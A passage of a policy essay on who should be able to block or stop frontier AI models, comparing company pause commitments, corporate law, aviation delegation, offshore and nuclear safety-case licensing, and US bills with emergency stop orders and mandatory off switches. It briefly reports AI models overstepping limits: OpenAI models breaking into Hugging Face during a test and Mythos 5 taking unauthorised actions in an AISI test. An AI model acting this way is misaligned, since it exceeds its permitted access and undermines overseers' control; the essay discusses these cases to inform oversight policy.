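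The committee's weakness is that its members are part-time directors who depend on management to tell them when something is wrong. They are also not very independent of the company they oversee. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, although the committee's chair is not allowed to.

### The case for deciding inside the company

Employees can see things that never reach an outside reviewer, such as failed tests, training logs and arguments between colleagues. They can also act on a model that no regulator knows about yet.

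OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how much this can matter. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm from its monitoring system is false.

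No government agency could do that in half an hour, because it would first have to find out that the training run existed. The measures were also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

This is good evidence that insiders can act quickly after an accident. Refusing a finished model is harder, because by then the company has spent the money to develop it and a competitor may be about to release its own.

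### How companies have used this authority

No board is publicly known to have refused, but that is weak evidence about what boards would do. Companies have little reason to publicise a refusal, and reviewers may have sent models back for more work without outsiders hearing of it. However, the two best-known tests of OpenAI's internal controls are not encouraging.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on users in India. The two companies' joint safety board had not approved the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024.

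In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it thought he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Although the dispute was not about a safety case, a board that wanted to block a major release would face pressure from the same employees and investors, many of whom would lose money from the decision.

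As GovAI explains, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment, its main promise to stop, in the February 2026 rewrite, before it ever had to act on it. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

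The argument is reasonable, but it applies to nearly every situation in which the promise would have mattered. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The procedure for changing the policy is also a problem. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the executives bound by a commitment can propose removing it.

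Anthropic still makes a narrower commitment. It promises to delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Otherwise it is free to pause but has not promised to. OpenAI has a similar escape clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

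OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best case for written commitments. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that the unreleased model might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that point, and that the company had never paused development over safety before. OpenAI kept a significant share of Astra's training and testing on hold until they could meet stricter security rules. When it released the model in September, it initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers.

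A rule written in advance seems to have changed what OpenAI did, and the outcome resembles a safety case accepted with conditions. But OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, the board or its committee, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone objected or was overruled. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model became this dangerous, but it was still promising a revision after Astra reached that point.

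Anthropic also stopped some training for several weeks that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acted after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

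### The six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced a delay to the company's next training run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer than six weeks if necessary. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when investors were presumably watching closely.

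The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much Anthropic's postponement of one training run would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff could keep finding better methods.

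Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic could lose customers in six weeks even if that time barely changes when somebody builds a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, which the forecast doesn't measure. It is too early to know whether the company will succeed.

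Lifland expected more from a less dramatic measure, Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He estimated that if the company continued this as AI took over more of the research, doing so would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He still wanted government to have the power to block models. He saw "many huge problems" with this but preferred it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest.

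### What directors owe shareholders and the public

American corporate law mostly allows directors to refuse a dangerous model but does not require them to. Directors of an ordinary company such as Alphabet owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on adequate information. Alphabet's board could therefore reject a model with little legal risk because a disaster would ruin the company. It would have more trouble defending a large loss that it accepted purely for the public's benefit.

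Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. This duty gives cautious directors more protection but gives the public very little power. Only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less, can sue to enforce it. Someone harmed by a pathogen that Model A helped to make might sue the company for the injury, but could not sue its directors for balancing those interests badly.

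A line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996 comes closest to giving directors a positive duty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, and must not ignore its warnings. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors on this basis after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. The case settled for $237.5 million.

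A frontier developer's board would take a legal risk if it had no system for learning about dangerous models. But directors can usually meet their legal duty by having such a system and paying attention to it, even if they then approve a model they should have rejected. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission is stricter, because it bars them from weighing shareholders' losses.

### What would make an internal veto credible

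Suppose a reviewer at the company that makes Model A discovers that the testers forgot to give the model web search. She recommends repeating the tests, which would take three weeks, but the chief executive wants to launch on Thursday.

Under rules like OpenAI's, the chief executive can overrule a safety reviewer and choose not to reappoint her the next year. It would help if a board committee with no executives on it appointed the reviewers, set their pay and had the sole power to remove them. Terms of several years would also make it easier for reviewers to refuse a model that the chief executive cares about. Reviewers should report directly to the committee, so that it doesn't hear about their objections only from the person who rejected them.

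Developers should also tell the public when executives overrule an internal reviewer. Anthropic sends the board and the Trust its internal feedback on each risk report and shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which helps protect against a quiet cover-up. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to tell the public about these decisions. A short notice each time, with the technical details removed, would show whether internal review ever leads to disagreement. Reviewers might soften their written objections to avoid embarrassing the company, so the notices would work best if reviewers also had secure tenure.

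Whistleblowing is the last resort. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of violations, updates the board on them quarterly and promises to protect the people who make them. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The company also says its non-disparagement agreements will not stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI investigates reported violations and lets employees request a summary of test results. California's SB 53 makes some of this compulsory by prohibiting retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

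These changes would make it harder for executives to suppress an objection, but they would not make a company willing to fall behind its competitors. The company would also still be paying the reviewer who was delaying its business.

### When employees act for the regulator

American aviation has tried a stronger arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it has never had enough engineers to check each part itself, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to make some findings on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who reported to it. Since 2009 Boeing has had an authorisation for a whole unit, and Boeing's managers selected and supervised the people in it.

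Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this arrangement. It added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it operate at low speeds, but the software still relied on a single sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

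The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing's unit was at first responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it was responsible for 79 of 91. In 2020 the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

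Delegation's share of the blame is debatable. American airlines had an excellent safety record for years under the same system, and an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was basically sound. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about MCAS. Even doing all the work themselves, FAA engineers might have missed the danger if Boeing had misled them too. But delegation clearly failed in one way, because the FAA had appointed people inside Boeing who could have warned it and did not.

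Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and give that person an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with a member's work face fines, and members may speak to the FAA directly. When a design has a new safety-critical feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the finding.

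These reforms partly worked. An expert review requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer chances to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The failure was in manufacturing rather than design approval, but it gave no reason to trust Boeing more.

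An AI regulator could copy several of the 2020 rules by approving each delegate inside a developer, guaranteeing delegates direct contact with the regulator, and fining executives who pressure them. But aviation delegates mostly check a design against detailed written requirements, and the FAA is supposed to examine the novel parts more closely itself. Frontier AI has few such requirements, and a new model's riskiest capabilities are usually the novel ones. A regulator that followed the aviation rules would therefore have to make most of the important decisions itself.

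## What happens when nothing may start until a licensing body accepts the case?

In offshore oil and nuclear power, a company must wait for a regulator's permission before it starts, and a safety case is a central part of its application. Regulators in these industries do reject safety cases. Australia's offshore regulator turned down about one in six in 2025. The bigger worry is that everyone who reads a safety case can be satisfied with it even though it misses a hazard that later kills people.

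### Piper Alpha and the duty to wait

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire grew much worse when pipelines from neighbouring platforms burst. The disaster killed 167 people.

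The British government asked Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to investigate. He found that official inspections had been too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. An inspector had visited in June, the month before the fire. In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also oversaw oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, and requiring every operator to submit a safety case.

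Regulations in 1992 made it illegal to operate an offshore installation without an accepted safety case. Existing installations could keep running while the regulator reviewed their cases, but only until November 1995. A legislature that licensed AI models would also have to decide how to treat models already in use, and a fixed deadline is one way to do that.

### How an operator gets a case accepted

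Australia also requires safety cases offshore. The regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), applies rules published in the Federal Register of Legislation (2024).

Before construction, a company planning a new production platform must describe its design to NOPSEMA early enough for the regulator's comments to influence the final version. The description must include the other designs the company considered and explain how it chose between them. NOPSEMA has 90 days to comment, and it cannot accept the later safety case unless the design adequately addresses those comments. The York researchers complained that AI safety cases start with a finished model, a problem these rules deal with directly.

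In the safety case, the operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess its likelihood and consequences, and list the measures that reduce the risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". Regulators usually take this to mean that the operator must keep adding protection until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. The operator must also show that it consulted its workforce. NOPSEMA can require an independent expert to validate the design, and the operator must satisfy NOPSEMA that the expert was competent and had access to the necessary data.

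NOPSEMA can then ask questions, giving the operator at least 30 days to answer. It must accept a case that suits the facility and meets the requirements, so it cannot refuse one because it dislikes the project. If it is not satisfied, it must let the operator revise and resubmit the case. If the new version also falls short, NOPSEMA must reject it. It can also accept a case with conditions, or for only one stage of a platform's life. Whatever it decides, it must give written reasons.

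NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new case and 30 to decide on a revised one. If it needs longer, it must tell the operator and propose a timetable. A late decision is still valid, and no rule treats silence as acceptance. An operator therefore gains nothing by overloading the reviewers, but it has little protection if they are slow.

Operators must revise their safety cases every five years, and sooner if the technical knowledge behind a case goes out of date, the risk rises significantly, or the facility loses a critical safeguard. If NOPSEMA rejects a revision, the previous case stays in force. This works well when the operator wanted to modify the platform, because it can carry on without the modification. But if the operator revised the case because something had become more dangerous, the platform may keep running under a case that both sides know is out of date, unless the regulator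 takes further action. The regulator must give at least 30 days' notice before withdrawing acceptance, although inspectors can prohibit a dangerous activity more quickly.

Acceptance does not relieve the operator of its other safety duties. After an accident, the operator cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that the regulator had accepted its safety case.

### How often NOPSEMA refuses

In 2025, NOPSEMA refused 2 of the 14 new safety cases it assessed and 18 of 99 revisions, or 20 of 113 in total. An earlier NOPSEMA table shows that it refused 7 of 57 in the first nine months of 2024. The 2025 share is approximate because a later annual table counts 94 revisions instead of 99.

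These figures probably understate how often reviewers found faults, since operators had a chance to fix their cases before a formal rejection. They also overstate how often a refusal stopped operations, because 18 of the 20 refusals concerned revisions, and the operators could normally continue under their existing safety cases.

NOPSEMA reports that it met its deadlines for all 114 safety cases on which it notified operators in 2025. But this figure is based on the first written notice, which under the regulations can be a notice that NOPSEMA needs more time, so operators may have waited much longer for a decision.

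It is harder to establish whether this makes platforms safer. Australian Energy Producers' *Work health and safety of workers in the offshore petroleum industry* (2020), a submission from the industry's trade association, describes a decline in injuries over decades. More recent figures are mixed. Offshore workers worked about 41 million hours in 2017–2019 and 42 million in 2023–2025. Between those periods, NOPSEMA's annual tables show that accidents that killed or seriously injured someone, or kept them off work for at least three days, rose from 34 to 75. Gas releases of 1 to 300 kilograms fell from 68 to 30.

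Australia required safety cases throughout both periods, so neither trend shows whether they work. The gas releases are more relevant, though, because an escape of gas started the Piper Alpha disaster, and the formal assessment is mainly meant to prevent major accidents. Even an excellent safety case may not prevent injuries such as falls from ladders.

International comparisons don't settle the question either. NOPSEMA's *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025* finds that Australia does well on major injuries against the average for eight other countries but worse on injuries that keep people off work for more than three days. Some of those countries, including Britain, also require safety cases.

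### Hold points in nuclear power

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives permission in stages. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids operating a reactor without a site licence, and ONR has broad discretion over whether to grant one (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*).

To get a licence, an applicant must show that it has a suitable site and an organisation capable of managing nuclear safety, but it does not yet need the full safety report that justifies construction. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), granting the licence early has advantages, because its conditions then bind the company while it develops the rest of the safety case.

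After that, the company must stop at stages called hold points until ONR consents in writing. The company needs a licence before it pours the first structural concrete that matters to nuclear safety, and ONR can require a separate permission for the pour itself. Under its *Licence condition handbook*, ONR can also withdraw a consent.

A regulator can refuse a licence even when it has no technical objection. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) did this in 2022 with Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, because of unresolved questions about the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land, according to The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence*. After the company settled both matters, ONR reassessed them and granted the licence, which still did not allow nuclear construction to begin.

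A problem with a shareholders' agreement can be a good reason to hold up a power station, because a company that doesn't control its site can't promise to keep it safe. Similarly, an AI regulator could refuse a developer that couldn't protect its model weights from theft, before anyone had tested a model.

Nuclear licensing is slow, however. ONR also assesses reactor designs before a company applies to build them at a particular site, and its assessment of the UK HPR1000 took about five years. A reactor may run for 60 years, so its owners can recover the cost of a long review, but a frontier model would be obsolete after a five-year wait. Even in nuclear power, the government wants faster decisions. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, wrote in the licensing guide that a task force had identified areas where the regulator could become more efficient.

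### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment containing a very hot air duct.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. BAE had left open about 40 per cent of the hazards it identified, often recommending only further work. QinetiQ endorsed the safety case without examining it properly.

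Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a shared belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", since Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years. The people preparing the safety case assumed what it was supposed to establish, so they treated the work as paperwork. In 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, but nobody recognised what this implied for the rest of the fleet. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

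Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases themselves encourage this kind of failure. In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argued that confirmation bias will tend to lead someone asked to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers start by asking how the system could cause harm, then design it to prevent that harm.

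The people who assess Model A could easily make the same mistake. If their job is to show that the model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, a score of 31 per cent will look like good news. Someone trying to show that it can help would probably give the model web search and let it attempt each problem ten times.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Haddon-Cave kept the method but recommended that the documents be shorter, written by the people who operate the system, and renamed "risk cases" to remind them to look for risks. Defenders also argue that engineers working through a checklist can be just as complacent, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed listing the reasons to doubt each claim and counting the claim as supported only when evidence has eliminated them.

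This answer is good as long as somebody is responsible for finding those doubts and has the power to act on them. For the Nimrod, nobody outside the programme had both. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, flew it and accepted its safety case, and the team responsible for the Nimrod had hired the independent adviser. The fleet also kept flying while BAE prepared the case, so it could fly whether or not BAE finished the case properly. The accident is therefore stronger evidence against safety cases as documents than against licensing. But a licensing body can share the applicant's assumptions, especially if it reads only what the applicant has written.

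### Proposals to license frontier models

The idea of licensing frontier AI gained prominence in 2023. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured a licensing agency for the most capable models. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper suggested that governments might require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. Developers would have to meet standards on risk assessment and outside scrutiny, but experts had yet to write those standards. The paper outlined possible policies and left open what would happen if the licensing body missed a deadline.

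In December 2024, five U.S. senators from both parties, including Mitt Romney, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and made accessible to users in the United States, if they were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cyber operations.

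Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. The office could then have chosen whether to review the model. If it found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, it could have prohibited the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The office would have had to explain its decision, and the developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the commerce secretary.

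The bill barred only the release of models that the office had prohibited, although people often describe such proposals as licensing schemes. A review could take 90 days, and the bill did not require the developer to wait for it to finish. A developer could have submitted its results and released the model the next day, unless the commerce secretary had used a power in the bill to set timelines. If the developer had published the weights, a later prohibition could not have recalled them.

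The bill also put much of the burden of proof on officials, although letting them demand more material from the developer would have helped. It lapsed when Congress ended its session, two weeks after the senators introduced it.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 revived interest in a formal process. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review of every frontier model before public release. Either CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, or licensed private auditors would have to decide whether the model was safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before everyone else.

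A mandatory review that a model had to pass would give CAISI a veto in the ordinary sense, although Sexton writes that the aim is not to give the government a standing veto over models because it already has one in practice. The memo argues more convincingly that this veto would be less arbitrary than the existing one, because the reviewers would examine every frontier model and explain their decisions as far as secrecy allowed.

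The memo sets no deadline. It recommends that decisions be time-limited and reversible where possible, which might mean that a ban would lapse unless officials renewed it, but it does not specify what happens to a model during the review. Sexton does warn that developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years.

| Scheme | What has to wait | Standard | If nobody decides |
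|---|---|---|---|
| Australian offshore oil and gas | Operating the facility | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | The facility waits |
| British nuclear power | Nuclear construction, then each hold point | Capable organisation, suitable site, adequate safety case for the stage | The project waits |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Wide release, possibly development | Safety standards still to be written | Not specified |
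| Senate bill, 2024 | Only models that officials have prohibited | No insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risk | The release goes ahead |
| Third Way, 2026 | Public release | A finding that the model is safe to release | Not specified |

Congress has enacted none of these proposals. In September 2026 senators also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board.

### What carries over to AI

Licensing is more practical for frontier AI than for most software because there are so few developers. NOPSEMA decided more than a hundred safety cases in 2025, while an AI regulator would deal with only a handful of companies. But those companies change their models constantly, so the regulator would probably spend most of its time on revisions, as NOPSEMA does. It would need to specify which changes require a new decision, and the Australian rules are a useful starting point. Under similar rules,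 a published way to bypass Model A's filters would count as the loss of a critical safeguard, and a new prompting method that doubled the model's score would mean the knowledge behind its safety case was out of date.

Licensing would also reduce the competitive pressure that undermines voluntary promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because its competitors would have carried on. A licensing body makes every developer in its market wait under the same rules, so a company loses less by being careful. Developers that sell only elsewhere would gain an advantage, though, and people could still download unlicensed models published abroad.

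If a regulator refused a new version of Model A, the developer could keep selling the old one, just as an Australian platform continues operating under its previous safety case. The developer would still lose money. OpenAI thought a twelve-day wait for GPT-5.6 was unsustainable, and a 90-day review could use up much of one American company's lead over the next. Officials would face heavy pressure to approve models quickly, particularly if a foreign competitor had just released a better one.

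The science is a more serious obstacle. Engineers understand how gas burns well enough to calculate how strong a blast wall should be, but nobody can yet calculate how much a score of 31 per cent on laboratory problems changes the chance of an epidemic. If a regulator had to accept every case that met the legal requirements, as in Australia, officials would have to write requirements that no one knows how to write. An AI regulator with ONR's broader discretion could refuse a case that it merely found unconvincing, but developers would then complain, as they did in June 2026, that they didn't know what would satisfy the government.

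The regulator could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing the reasons for each decision, which would show later applicants what had and had not persuaded officials. It should also run its own tests and pay people to argue against each safety case. Otherwise it could approve a persuasive document for the same reasons the Ministry of Defence approved the Nimrod's safety case.

Copying the offshore rules or the AI bills unchanged would also leave a gap before release. The 2024 bill defined deployment as giving people outside the company access to a model, so a developer could have used the model internally without telling the office. Sexton wants evaluations to continue throughout development, but the mandatory decision comes at public release. A licence required only for public release would not have covered the test from which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

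Nuclear licensing is a better model here than offshore oil regulation. A regulator could license the developer first, judging its security, its monitoring and whether anyone inside has the authority to stop a training run. It could then set hold points before the largest training runs, before widespread internal use and before release. It could require less at the early hold points, such as proof that the weights are secure, because reviewers are better at judging security than at predicting what an untrained model will do.

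The regulator would have to find out when a developer had reached a hold point. An inspector can see whether a company has poured the concrete for a reactor, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. The regulator would therefore need computing records from the developer or its cloud supplier, and staff who could tell when those records were incomplete.

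## Should a regulator be able to stop a model that is otherwise allowed?

Under a stop-order system, a developer can release a model without approval, and the release stays lawful unless an official intervenes. Most releases therefore avoid the delay that is the main drawback of licensing. A regulator should have the power to issue stop orders, because someone must be able to act when a model already on sale turns out to be dangerous. But most of the American proposals of 2026 reserve this power for emergencies, and a safety case can be very bad even when there is no emergency.

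The European Commission already has a power of this kind. The most detailed American attempt to create one for AI is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July.

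### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose Model A is on sale and an outside evaluator licensed under the bill repeats its laboratory test with web search switched on. The model now solves 80 per cent of the problems instead of 31. If the evaluator concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

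The secretary can then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger, without a technical assessment. Normally the secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to present its side and fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the secretary can issue the order first, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order must describe the conduct that creates the risk and the conditions for lifting the restriction. It can be quite narrow. For example, the secretary could cut off anonymous accounts but let vetted laboratories keep using Model A, or suspend the model only until the developer repairs a particular filter.

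The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. This is much more than Anthropic received in June. However, the secretary or an officer the secretary has chosen judges the hearing.

A provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep Model A off the market for longer, the secretary must replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the secretary has published relevant assessment methods, the finding must include the results of applying them. The secretary must also consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need their agreement. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary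 can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

These deadlines favour the developer. If it requests a hearing on day 10 and the secretary takes the full 30 days to rule, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the secretary misses that date, Model A can go back on sale. The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and could not issue another provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed. An overworked department could therefore lose a good case by being a day late. Australia's offshore rules have the opposite effect, since an operator with a new platform has to wait if the regulator is slow.

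A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. Once the order was final, the federal district court in Washington could set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so under section 8 the whole episode could have ended before a judge could review the evidence. The secretary would have to publish final orders. Provisional orders would not have to be published, but congressional committees would receive them within three days.

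Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not escape it by modifying and renaming Model A.

Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some improvised orders, but an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign armies, might still be able to use export law.

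### Poor safety cases that would escape an order

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers cases where the model does this by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

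Model A's score of 31 per cent would justify rejecting its safety case, but until the test is repeated with web search, it would not justify an order to stop the model, because a badly designed test is not evidence that the model is dangerous. Similarly, outside reviewers criticised Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not find that the model was about to hurt anyone.

Other safety cases would not be covered because the harm they overlook falls outside the definition. For example, a model could write a faulty software update that an engineer approves and that crashes millions of computers, as CrowdStrike's did. The damage could easily exceed $1 billion without involving a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. Thousands of small frauds committed with a model's help might also fall outside the definition, because no single incident would be large enough.

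The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, section 8 will not cover those models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold ten times lower, combined with a test of the developer's size, and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on what models can do.

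The word "imminent" may not prevent the secretary from acting before a disaster is close. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be further off. The secretary could argue that Model A poses a present risk from the day it goes on sale, even if an amateur would need a year to make a pathogen with it. The developer would reply that Congress did not create an emergency power for harms a year away. Both readings are plausible, and the choice between them would greatly change how often the secretary could act. It would be better for Congress to settle this in the text than to leave it to the first lawsuit.

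### Orders to fix an inadequate safety case

Under the July bill, even in ordinary times, an evaluator judges whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate to keep a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. If the evaluator recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer must send that opinion to the Commerce Department.

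Developers who skip these steps face fines of up to $1 million a day. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes no general power to make a developer improve safeguards that the evaluator finds inadequate. Officials could receive a highly critical opinion and be unable to act on it until the danger became an emergency.

Trahan's November 2026 revision would fill this gap by letting an official order a developer to correct inadequate risk reduction. Targeted News Service reports that she released a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The official could tell Model A's developer to repeat the test with web search, or to limit the model to vetted laboratories, without first predicting a catastrophe. That comes much closer to rejecting a safety case in the ordinary sense. The power's strength will depend on whether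 the official must prove that the safeguards are inadequate, and on whether the model stays on sale during a dispute.

Three other House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published the outline of a SAFE AI Act on the same day. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy wants companies to be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, which is roughly the purpose of a safety case. But Jacobs described the power to stop a model as an emergency authority, for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors are still taking advice on the wording.

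Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another bill, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, that would require the most powerful models to have a working off switch so that companies could obey a shutdown order. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

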